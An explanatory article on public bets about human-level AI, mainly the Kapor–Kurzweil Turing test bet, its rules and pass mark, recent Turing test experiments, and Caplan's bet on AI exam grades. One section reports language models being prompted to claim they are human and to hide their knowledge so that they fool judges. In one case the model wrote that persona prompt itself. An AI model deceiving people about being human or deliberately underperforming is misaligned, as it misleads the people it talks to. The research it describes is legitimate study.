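# Public bets on human-level AI and how they are judged

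## How a public bet on AI is put together

In a public bet on AI, two named people who disagree about what AI systems will be able to do by some date publicly stake money on the answer. Such bets have become a small but regular part of the argument over human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best known of them in 2002. Since then the economist Bryan Caplan has bet on exam grades, the writer Scott Alexander on pictures that AI draws from written prompts, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on a list of tasks. Others have staked money on benchmark scores, economic growth and mathematics.

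Forecasts are plentiful and carry little risk for the people who make them. Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002), in *Wanna Bet?*, a feature in the magazine *Wired*, dismissed them as talk that people rarely revisit. A bet adds a deadline, a stake, an agreed way to decide who won, and a counterparty who thinks the forecast is wrong. The counterparty helps make the forecast precise, because someone who stands to lose money will object to a vague word before the bet starts. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, argued in the same feature that public wagers sharpen people's logic and filter out the halfhearted. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. The prices fell by almost half, and Kelly credited Simon's win with transforming the environmental movement, which is a large effect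 to attribute to one wager. His claim that wagers sharpen logic is easier to believe. When Kelly bet $1,000 against the writer Kirkpatrick Sale's forecast that civilization would collapse by 2020, the two had to spell out which disasters would count.

### Why human-level AI needs a proxy

Human-level AI is a poor subject for a bet because no instrument measures it, and people who look at the same system disagree about whether it understands anything. Two bettors who agreed only on "human-level AI by 2029" would still disagree in 2029 about whether it had been achieved. So bettors choose a proxy milestone, a measurable achievement that stands in for human-level ability.

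The choice of proxy for human-level AI is part of the disagreement. Kapor and Kurzweil settled on the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. In the arguments published with their bet, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), both treated easier tests as insufficient. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he thought that both relied on recalling stored facts. Kurzweil counted chess as a "narrow" Turing test that a machine had already passed, and argued that no set of tricks would get a machine through the broad test without fully human-level intelligence.

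A conversation test is a close proxy for human intelligence, but its result is less clear because someone has to judge the conversations. A chess result or an exam mark is easier to interpret, but a machine may achieve it in a way that nobody would call human.

### The parts of a bet

The proposition is the statement the two sides bet on, together with its deadline. The resolution criteria are the written conditions under which it counts as true or false, and are usually longer than the proposition. In 2002 Dave Winer, who ran a software company, bet Martin Nisenholtz of the New York Times that weblogs would outrank the paper's website by 2007. That proposition alone could be read in many ways. The criteria, as Baer and colleagues reported them, were five Google searches on keywords for the top five news stories, which someone still had to choose. Winer needed a blog to rank above the Times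 site in at least three of the searches. The two men also agreed that Nisenholtz would win if the Times itself ran a blog that came out on top.

The odds are the ratio between what the two sides risk. They fix an implied probability, which is the probability at which a bettor would break even. Suppose a bettor risks an amount L to win an amount W, and the outcome they back has probability p. They gain W with probability p and lose L with probability 1 − p, so on average they make

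pW − (1 − p)L.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives

p = L / (L + W).

With even stakes, L equals W and p is 50%. A bettor who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even at 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The person on the other side risks $4 to win $1, so needs at least an 80% chance that the proposition is false. The physicist Richard Feynman bet at 50 to 1 that left-right symmetry holds in subatomic reactions, and lost in 1957. Anyone who risks $50 to win $1 has to be right about 98% of the time to break even.

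Someone who accepts even odds in the hope of profit must put their chances at 50% or better, but this is only a minimum, and the true figure could be higher. In 2008 the investor Warren Buffett bet $1 million, at even odds, that hedge funds chosen by the firm Protégé would not beat a stock index fund over ten years. Buffett put his own chances at 60% and Protégé put its at 85%, according to a *Fortune* article quoted in Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. The two figures add up to 145%, so at least one side was overconfident, but the bet made sense to each by its own estimate. Bettors may also want something besides money, such as publicity, which makes the odds an even weaker guide to what they believe.

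The judge is the person, panel or institution that decides whether the criteria were met. Many bets never need one because the loser concedes, which can happen before the deadline and with or without a formal ruling. Other bets need a judge that will outlast the bettors. Two researchers on aging, Jay Olshansky and Steven Austad, bet on whether anyone born in 2000 would live to 150. Neither expected to see the result, so they left the decision to a panel and the prize to the winner's heirs.

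The bettors also need to arrange payment, since a bet on AI may run for years. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk describes three ways to do this. People who trust each other can confirm the terms by email, and the loser pays at the end. If more money is at stake or they trust each other less, both can pay into an investment account that goes to the winner, although one of them might still cheat or disappear. If they trust each other very little, jefftk recommends using a third party, the website Long Bets.

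### Long Bets

Kelly and Stewart Brand, who founded the early online community the Well, set up Long Bets in 2002. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it. The wager between Kapor and Kurzweil is the first on the Long Bets list.

A bet on Long Bets usually begins as a prediction. The predictor pays $50 to publish it under their real name, with an argument for why the subject matters and why they expect to be right. The subject must have some social or scientific importance, and the prediction must run for at least two years. Anyone may challenge it with a counter-argument. If the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on stakes, and the prediction becomes a bet once the foundation approves. The minimum stake was $1,000 in 2002 and later fell to $200 a side.

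Both sides pay at the start. The money counts as a donation to the foundation, which invests it, keeps half of the growth to run the service, and at the end sends the rest to the winner's chosen charity. Kelly explains that this arrangement avoids the laws against wagering. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise, the foundation decides. The first bet to reach a result was easy to settle. The actor Ted Danson had bet that the Boston Red Sox would win baseball's World Series before the US men's soccer team won the World Cup. The Red Sox won in October 2004, according to a newspaper report in the Long Now Foundation's *Long Bet the Red Sox Win So Does Danson*.

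Odds on the site are always even, and there are no partial wins. The foundation argues that a plain win or loss forces both sides to be clear about their terms. But even odds also rule out bets on some real disagreements. If one person gives a milestone a 10% chance and another gives it 30%, both would expect to profit from a bet at 4 to 1, but at even odds neither would back the milestone.

The foundation's share of the growth further raises the confidence a donor needs to justify a bet. In *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, jefftk (2019) asks how confident a donor must be before a Long Bet does more for their charity than investing the money and giving it away later. Suppose each side puts in $200, and investments double over the life of the bet. A donor who skipped the bet would have $400 to give. The joint pot of $400 would grow to $800, the foundation would keep $200 of the growth, and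 the winner's charity would get $600. If the donor sees no value in the opponent's charity, they break even with a 400/600, or about 67%, chance of winning. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern makes a similar complaint about the lost growth and also counts the $50 fee as a cost.

A bet between two people fixes the odds on the day they agree to it. On a prediction market such as Manifold or a forecasting site such as Metaculus, many people put probabilities on a question that is later resolved, and the crowd's estimate moves as they change their minds. Metaculus forecasters also build a track record over many questions, which a single bet can't provide.

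### David Levy's chess bet

The simplest precedent for the AI bets long predates Long Bets. In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, attended a workshop on machine intelligence in Edinburgh. At a party there, he won a friendly game of chess against John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leading figure in AI. McCarthy replied that within ten years a computer program would be able to beat Levy. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and their host, the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of the bet, as Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*.

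Levy was earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled that the three shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 and that nobody wrote the terms down. Seymour Papert of MIT joined later, and was so confident in the machines that he proposed a term of five years. Levy told Papert that this would be unfair to him and accepted his bet with a term of ten years instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, joined next. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share and added a side bet that, if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop.

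| Counterparty | Stake | Joined | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | £250 | 1968 | Yes |
| Donald Michie | £500 (£250 at first) | 1968 | Yes |
| Seymour Papert | £250 | About 1969 | Yes |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | £250 | Early 1970s | No |

Levy's bet came to £1,250 in total, at even stakes. Until 1977, Levy thought no program was good enough for a formal challenge match, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. A six-game match against Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, settled the bet in 1978 at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. Levy sat in a soundproof booth in a dinner suit, while the program ran on a Control Data mainframe in Minnesota, connected by an open telephone line.

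Levy (1978) described the match in his column for *The Spectator*. In the first game he underestimated a sacrifice and fell into a terrible position, but the program failed to win an ending in which it was three pawns up, and the game was a draw. He won the second and third by what he called doing nothing, but doing it very carefully. He made quiet moves and waited for the program, which could not calculate far ahead, to spoil its own position. A win in chess counts one point and a draw half a point, so he now had 2½ points and needed only another half to tie the match, which was enough to win the bet. He felt safe enough to try sharp tactical play in the fourth game, and lost. In the fifth he went back to waiting and won, which made the score 3½–1½, and the two sides did not play the sixth game.

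Settling the bet took no interpretation, because the rules of chess make every finished game a win, a loss or a draw, and adding up the points decides the match. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the moves of all five games, so anyone can still check the result. The £1,250 depended only on the score, not on whether the program understood chess or on Levy's view that most players would find it hard to tell from the fifth game which side was the master and which the computer.

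Another of Levy's chess bets did need a judge. In 1977 he wagered a case of Scotch against a case of vodka that the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov could not get a computer to play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly for both sides. Because judging correct play takes an expert, the two men agreed on Yuri Averbakh, a Soviet authority on endgames, as arbiter. About a year later Levy learned that he had lost. The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* includes this story and a letter from February 1979, in which Levy reported that three of his four opponents in the main bet had paid promptly, while Kozdrowicki had not responded "in a positive fashion" to calls and letters.

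Even the main bet had unclear terms, though the result meant they were never tested. McCarthy had said at the party that a program would be able to beat Levy, and one did in the fourth game. Levy kept his money because the bet was on a match, not a single game. The match started on 26 August and, according to his letter, ran into September, past the deadline he remembered shaking hands on. If Chess 4.7 had come back to win, the two sides could have disputed whether it had won in time, and they had no written agreement to consult.

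McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his check. He wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and all the real progress had come from "brute force" programs that examined huge numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way. Levy then bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no program would beat him for another five years, and he won that bet too, against the program Cray Blitz in 1984. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Levy had predicted the score, and he explained it by saying that the program could "just see too much."

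## The Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test bet for 2029

Mitchell Kapor wrote the proposition for the first Long Bet in 2002: "By 2029 no computer – or 'machine intelligence' – will have passed the Turing Test." Kurzweil took the other side. The stake is $20,000, or $10,000 each at Long Bets' usual even odds. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

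Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test at any time before the end of 2029, about three years from now. "By 2029" could also have meant the beginning of that year, so the detailed terms favor him on this point. Language models have already passed several Turing tests, but all were much shorter than the one Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on.

### Why each man expected to win

In the essays that accompany the bet, Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about what a machine would need to talk like a person. Kapor thought it would need something like a human life. People have bodies, they are in constant contact with their surroundings, and their emotions shape what they can think. A computer has none of this, so it lacks the experiences people draw on when they talk about themselves. He concluded that it could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it."

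Kapor also doubted that a machine could get the missing knowledge by reading scanned books, as Kurzweil proposed. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A machine that had read a whole library would therefore still have gaps that a judge could find. He added that AI researchers had a record of overpromising. In the 1980s, investors funded companies building expert systems, programs meant to match human specialists, and many of the companies failed when the programs turned out to work only in narrow domains.

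Kurzweil split the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second, which gives 20 million billion operations per second for a human brain. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that figure before 2020 because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, according to which computing power per dollar grows exponentially. He argued that this growth continues because engineers move to a new technology whenever the old one reaches its limits, as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors.

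Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. By his count, scientists had already worked out about two dozen of its several hundred regions. He predicted that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries and record the connections between neurons. Engineers would then build a machine on the same principles and educate it, partly by having it read all human literature and millions of websites. He agreed with Kapor that emotion would be the hardest part, but he thought that emotion is also something the brain does and that engineers could reproduce it. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002), he called Kapor's essay a concise statement of "the classic arguments" against such machines arriving within several decades.

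Engineers built conversational machines by training large neural networks to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. This was neither man's route, since it didn't involve scanning a brain or giving the machine a body. Kurzweil was right that computing power would keep growing and that the machine would do much of its learning by reading, but wrong that the brain had to be reverse-engineered first. Kapor underestimated how much a machine could learn about feelings and everyday life from text alone.

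Some evidence still supports his point about tacit knowledge. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### The rules

Turing left out many practical details when he described his test in 1950, including how long the questioning should last and how sophisticated the judges should be. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) consulted with Kapor to fill in these details, producing a six-step procedure.

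1. A committee of three takes charge. Kurzweil or his delegate has one seat and Kapor or his delegate has another. Those two choose a third member with a middle-ground position. If they can't agree, or if one of the men is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation fills the seat.
2. Kurzweil, a committee member or the foundation calls a session and supplies one computer. A person who calls a session before the final one in 2029 has to find the money for it, and the foundation can refuse to run more than two of these early sessions.
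3. The committee chooses three judges and three foils, the people who take part alongside the machine. The judges should not know the foils, either personally or by reputation.
4. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours. This comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The computer and the foils all try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may invent a life story.
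5. Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine. The computer passes this verdict test if at least two of the three judges label it human.
6. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes this rank test if its median rank is at least equal to the median rank of two or more foils.

The computer has to pass both the verdict test and the rank test. With three judges, the median is the middle of the three ranks. If the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, its median is 3. If the foils have medians of 4, 2 and 1, the computer matches or beats two of the three foils and passes the rank test.

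The rules don't require a judge to label exactly one candidate a machine, so an unsure judge could label all four human. The rank test makes it harder for a computer to pass because of such verdicts. A computer that three unsure judges labeled human would still fail if it came last in every ranking.

The definition of a human also matters more now than it did in 2002. Kurzweil defined a human as a person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, either internally (such as a neural implant) or externally (such as a separate computer). He and Kapor were presumably worried about augmented people of the future, but the definition also covers the judges, so a judge apparently could not use AI-detection software to check a suspicious answer.

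The two men can change rules that are inconsistent, unfair or infeasible, or that conflict with Turing's intent of determining human-level intelligence in a machine. Both must agree to a change, but if one of them is unavailable, the committee decides. The committee also writes the detailed instructions for each session, including the measures against cheating, which gives it considerable influence over how hard the test will be.

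### The missing pass mark

A session consists of at least three trials. Each trial is a full round of interviews, verdicts and rankings, so a session takes at least 72 hours of interviewing. Kapor and Kurzweil specified what a computer must do to pass a trial, but not how many trials it must pass.

On the most literal reading, the computer needs to pass only one of the three trials, because the sentence that defines a pass mentions only the verdict test and the rank test. But it would be strange to require three trials and then ignore two failures. Requiring a majority would be natural, and Kapor could argue that the computer must pass all three.

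The number of trials the computer must pass makes a large difference to its overall chance of passing the test. If it has a probability p of passing each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes at least one of three with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, at least two with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and all three with probability p³. The table gives these probabilities for p = 50% and p = 56%.

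| Trials the computer must pass | 50% chance per trial | 56% chance per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 92% |
| A majority | 50% | 59% |
| All three | 12.5% | 18% |

The 56% column represents a perfect impersonator. In this case, the judges cannot tell the four candidates apart, so they rank them at random and label the one they rank last a machine. Counting the possible rankings shows that the computer passes both tests in 9 cases out of 16, or about 56% of the time. If the committee required a pass in all three trials, even this computer would fail more than four sessions in five.

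Kurzweil can make up for some of this with repeated attempts. A single successful session wins him the bet, while a failed one costs only the money spent running it. If there were two early sessions and a final one, and the computer had to pass a majority of the three trials in a session, a computer with a 50% chance of passing each trial would win him the bet 87.5% of the time. If it had to pass all three trials in a session, he would still win about 33% of the time.

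Real trials may not be independent. If the same judges and foils took part in all three, the judges would get to know the foils, and a computer that changed its story would stand out as the newcomer. The rules do not require new judges or foils for each trial, so the committee would also have to decide whether to replace them.

### Turing tests so far

The first widely reported pass came in 2014, and both bettors rejected it. Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. The University of Reading used this prediction as the pass mark in a competition, and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed after it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In *The Imitation Game According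 To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) note that this may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. They also think the organizers were wrong to treat Turing's prediction as a pass mark.

Kurzweil would have won the bet if Eugene Goostman's result had counted, but he found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript to show why. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the Turing test. Kapor answered "Not at all" when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the test had been rigorous enough to settle the bet.

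Very short conversations remain difficult to judge. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an online game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million people held two-minute chats with strangers or bots. The players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. In their own experiment, Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats of four, and participants still sometimes mistook the models for people.

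*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a more controlled test, in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and then chose which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same prompt, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

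Almost a quarter of judges picked ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, as the human over the real person, so many of them must have been guessing or looking at the wrong things. That is a reason for caution about the method, but guessing alone cannot explain GPT-4.5's score, because judges who guessed would have picked it half the time.

The persona, an introverted, chill, nerdy college student who was into internet culture, had a lot to do with the result. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, reused transcripts from these conversations, which came from 284 participants who each took part in eight five-minute rounds. Among the 557 pairs of longer conversations they kept, human judges had correctly identified the person in about 69% of pairs when the machine had no persona and 40% when it had one.

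A follow-up appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. It covered both five-minute and 15-minute conversations, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result by following Turing's instructions more closely. Turing introduced his test with a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and a questioner has to work out which of two hidden players is the man. He then asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The researchers ran 37 rounds of each version, with no time limit. Questioners identified the man 43% of the time, which was no better than chance, but they identified GPT-4-Turbo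 in all but one round (97%).

The missing time limit is only one of several possible reasons for this result. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5. The researchers also told it to play a student at their university in New Zealand who answered in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and with frequent grammatical errors, a style few students use in chat. The experiment shows that this model was easy to catch with this prompt, but not that a newer model with a better prompt would fail when the judges have as long as they like.

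The Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen in May 2026 partly fills that gap. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than models had done in English, because there is less Finnish text to train on and spoken Finnish differs sharply from written Finnish. They registered their prediction in advance that judges would beat chance. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the persona prompt itself, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

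In 36 games, 17 judges (47%) correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial language as a sign that a person was writing. They cited it in 23 exchanges and were right in only 2, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially.

Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. This is a fairly weak standard with only 36 games, since a 95% confidence interval around their result would include an accuracy of about two in three. The games were also less thorough than their length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests. Every participant answered another player's questions as well as asking their own, and judges asked only about five questions each on average.

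The table sets these tests beside the bet.

| Test | Length | Judges | Machine | Judges who took it for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet's rules | 2 hours per candidate | 3, chosen by the committee | Any computer | At least 2 of 3 needed, plus the rank test |
| Reading, 2014 | 5 minutes | Competition judges | Eugene Goostman as a 13-year-old boy | 33% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | 5 minutes for two chats | Drawn from 284 participants | GPT-4.5 as a nerdy student | 73% |
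| Temtsin and colleagues, 2025 | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 37 non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo as a formal student | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen, 2026 | 30 to 100 minutes, about 5 questions | 36 participants | ChatGPT 5.2 with a prompt it wrote | 44%, with 8% undecided |

In a larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected 72,191 judgments from 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included captioning images and estimating colors.

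### What two hours would add

In the five-minute test, a judge who divided the time equally spent two and a half minutes with the machine. Under the bet's rules, a judge would spend two hours with it, 48 times as long. The judge would also spend six hours with the three foils, which gives plenty of material for comparison.

A judge could use this time to test the machine's life story. The foils can tell the truth about themselves, but the computer has to invent a past, and Kurzweil conceded in 2002 that most people could not invent a fully convincing one. A judge could ask about a candidate's first job early on, return to it an hour later through a question about money or friends, and see whether the details fit. Forgetting is unlikely to give a current model away, since two hours of typing produces only some thousands of words and the model can keep all of them available. It might have more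 trouble staying in character, because a person gets tired, bored or irritated over two hours and a judge could watch for this.

A longer interview would also give judges time to change their approach. Half of the Finnish judges began with the style of the language, which was the most misleading cue they used. The judges were more accurate when they relied on what they knew about the abilities and quirks of language models, although they did so in only 24 exchanges and the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Judges who have time for only five questions may never try that approach.

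Kapor would have recommended asking about the body and the physical world. Such questions came up in 14 exchanges, and the judges were wrong as often as they were right. This sample is too small to refute him, but it gives no sign that asking about bodily experience is a reliable way to identify a machine.

The transcripts that Hager and colleagues studied suggest that more skilled judges could be more accurate even without more time. Human judges were right in about 55% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% of the same pairs, and GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, in 89%, so the conversations contained clues that most people missed. Some of the advantage may come from the best AI judges being newer than the models they judged, and they may have seen text from those models in training. GPTZero also uses statistics of word choice that a person can't calculate mentally. Still, a judge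 who practiced on similar transcripts might learn to notice some of the same patterns.

Some evidence suggests that the length of a conversation has little effect on judges' accuracy, but it doesn't extend to two-hour conversations. Temtsin and colleagues found that the duration of a game had no significant effect on whether the questioner was right. But their questioners stopped whenever they had made up their minds, and all but one identified the machine, which left almost no errors to compare with duration. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and judges' accuracy, but all of their conversations came from five-minute rounds.

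The committee's choice of judges may matter as much as the time they get. In the five-minute tests, people who reported knowing more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. But general familiarity is different from skill gained by studying how these models fail, so Kapor's delegate would have good reason to ask for specialists. Kurzweil's delegate could answer that Turing wrote in 1950 of an "average" interrogator, and said in 1952 that the questioner should not be an expert on machines. On points the rules don't cover, the committee is supposed to follow the 1950 paper, which helps Kurzweil here.

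A two-hour interview with a determined judge would probably be considerably harder than any test a model has passed, though nobody has run a test that shows how much harder. GPT-4.5 beat people by a wide margin in the five-minute test, so a machine could do somewhat worse in a longer interview and still pass.

### Would a machine have to lie and play dumb?

Some forecasters think Kurzweil could lose for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Companies generally train their chatbots to admit they are AI. A commenter on the Manifold question *AGI When?* argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, which "pretty much guarantees that by the letter, Kurzweil should lose."

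The experiments count against this. Researchers have repeatedly got commercial models to pose as people with only a prompt. In the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the prompt itself and included an instruction to claim to be human if asked. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that Jones called the test a "game about lying for the models" and said that they seem to be really good at it.

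Developers could make future models refuse to pretend to be human. But whoever calls a session can choose any computer, and anyone with the skill and hardware can retrain a model whose weights are public, such as Llama 3.1. The honesty of consumer chatbots would therefore be an obstacle only if nobody prepared a machine for the test.

A related worry is that judges could identify a machine because it is too capable. A candidate that could answer any question about medieval law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar within seconds would obviously not be a person, so it would have to hide most of its knowledge to pass. The same commenter recalled an argument that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the AI was not "dumb enough."

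It is not hard to make a model hide its knowledge. The Finnish prompt told ChatGPT 5.2 that it had an imperfect memory, did not know everything and should not try to seem intelligent. The prompt for GPT-4-Turbo included a delay before each answer to imitate thinking and typing. If judges identified a computer only because it knew too much, Kurzweil could argue that the test no longer measured what Turing intended. That is one of the four grounds for changing the rules, but he would still need Kapor's agreement to change them.

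The importance of acting also creates a problem for Kurzweil's argument that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test with the help of a persona, and sounding like a bored student does not show that a machine can do everything a person can. Kurzweil can reply that a five-minute test is not properly designed, which is consistent with his rejection of Eugene Goostman. But then even high scores on short tests do little to show that he was right about human-level intelligence.

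### Where the bet stands

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has held an official session, and neither man has publicly conceded. Kurzweil has not changed his date. In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from itmania.hu, described him as standing by his decades-old forecast for around 2029. In November he told *Fortune* that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done" (*Will AI ever attain consciousness?*, 2026), but he was talking about merging brains with AI, not about the bet.

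Kurzweil could call a session now. The main reasons to wait are the cost, the embarrassment of a failure and the likelihood that machines will be better at imitating humans in 2029. He and Kapor could also settle the bet without a session by agreeing on who won. Kapor might concede if he came to believe that a machine could pass, or Kurzweil might concede if he could not find one that would imitate a human.

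Forecasters have leaned toward Kurzweil. In October 2025, 525 forecasters on Metaculus together gave an 85% chance that an AI would complete the bet's test before 2030, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In July 2025, the price of *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* on Manifold implied a 60% chance that he would win. Both figures predate the Finnish test and the 2026 follow-up to the five-minute tests.

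Part of the difference may come from the wording. The Manifold question resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so traders have to allow for the chance that a capable machine exists but nobody enters it, or that the committee chooses a strict pass mark. Barnett's question also refers to the test in the bet, but its title is about a machine's performance, and forecasters may have given less thought to how the test would be run. The two sites also attract different people and reward them differently. Manifold traders have to tie up their play money for years to profit from a price they think is too low, so they have less reason to correct it.

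The 85% figure is also hard to reconcile with another Metaculus forecast from the same time. Forecasters' central estimate for when an AI would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test was May 10, 2029, which implies about a 50% chance by that date, less than eight months before the bet's deadline. Either forecasters expected Kapor and Kurzweil's committee to run an easier test, or the 85% was too high.

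## Bryan Caplan's bet that AI would not earn A's on his exams

The economist Bryan Caplan bet on how AI would do on the midterm exams he already gives his students at George Mason University in Virginia. As a proxy for human-level AI, these exams take far less organizing than a two-hour Turing test. Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that existing AI could beat most of their economics students. To check, Caplan gave ChatGPT his Fall 2022 midterm in labor economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. In a post of January 9, 2023, which Barnett quotes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan called this "even worse than I expected."

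Later that month, Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, explained why he doubted that much better results would follow soon. He reasoned from the base rate for new technologies, estimating that at least 95% grossly overpromise and underdeliver. Enthusiasm for AI looked to him more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction.

One reader replied that anyone who always predicts failure will be right about 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters. But a base rate is only a starting point, and good evidence can overcome even the 19 to 1 odds that 95% implies. A bigger weakness in Caplan's argument is that his base rate was about whether technologies live up to their promises, while the bet was about exam marks. AI could fail to deliver what businesses were promised and still get an A in labor economics.

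The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought Caplan was misreading the D. He compared GPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, similarly emphasized the rate of progress, writing that ten years earlier a program usually could not even give a coherent answer to an economics question. He challenged Caplan to a bet, although he had also bet on slower AI progress in a separate wager.

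### The terms

Caplan published these terms in January 2023.

1. By January 30, 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects.
2. The AI takes each exam only once.
3. Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them, on the same scale. An A- counts as an A.
4. If the AI gets an A on at least five of the six exams, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500.
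5. Barnett pays his $500 in advance, in January 2023.
6. If Barnett suspects a flawed exam or unfair grading, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist both men accept. This referee can exclude the exam and replace it with the midterm before it.
7. If the referee excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his $500 back.
8. If death or incapacity stops either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the $500.

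The payout terms are ambiguous, but the sensible reading is that Barnett gets $1,000 if he wins, made up of the $500 he has already handed over and $500 of Caplan's. If the $500 Caplan would owe him were only his own money coming back, Barnett would just break even by winning, as he would if the bet were canceled.

On that reading, the stakes are even and the implied probability is 50%, but Caplan has the use of Barnett's money for up to six years. At 4% interest, $500 would grow to about $633 over six years, so Barnett would need about a 63% chance of collecting $1,000 to do as well as by investing. According to the terms, the two men had already allowed for expected inflation, but no adjustment is visible in the amounts, which are both $500.

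Needing five A's out of six makes the bet much harder for Barnett than a bet on a single exam. If the AI has a probability p of getting an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, the chance of at least five is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶.

Caplan later wrote that he would not have been surprised by an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If the AI had a 50% chance of an A on each exam, Barnett's chance of winning would be 7/64, or about 11%, so Caplan could expect to win even if AI became a fairly good student. Barnett's chance rises to 66% at 80% per exam, and to 89% at 90%. These figures treat the exams as independent, which they would not be, since the same AI would take all six and the same person would grade them. Barnett would still lose if the AI missed an A on two exams.

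### Two A's for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Barnett tried it on the labor economics midterm. He gave it one attempt per question and no hints. He tried to imitate what he called Caplan's nitpicky grading and still gave it 66 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A. But he was not yet sure that current AI could win him the bet.

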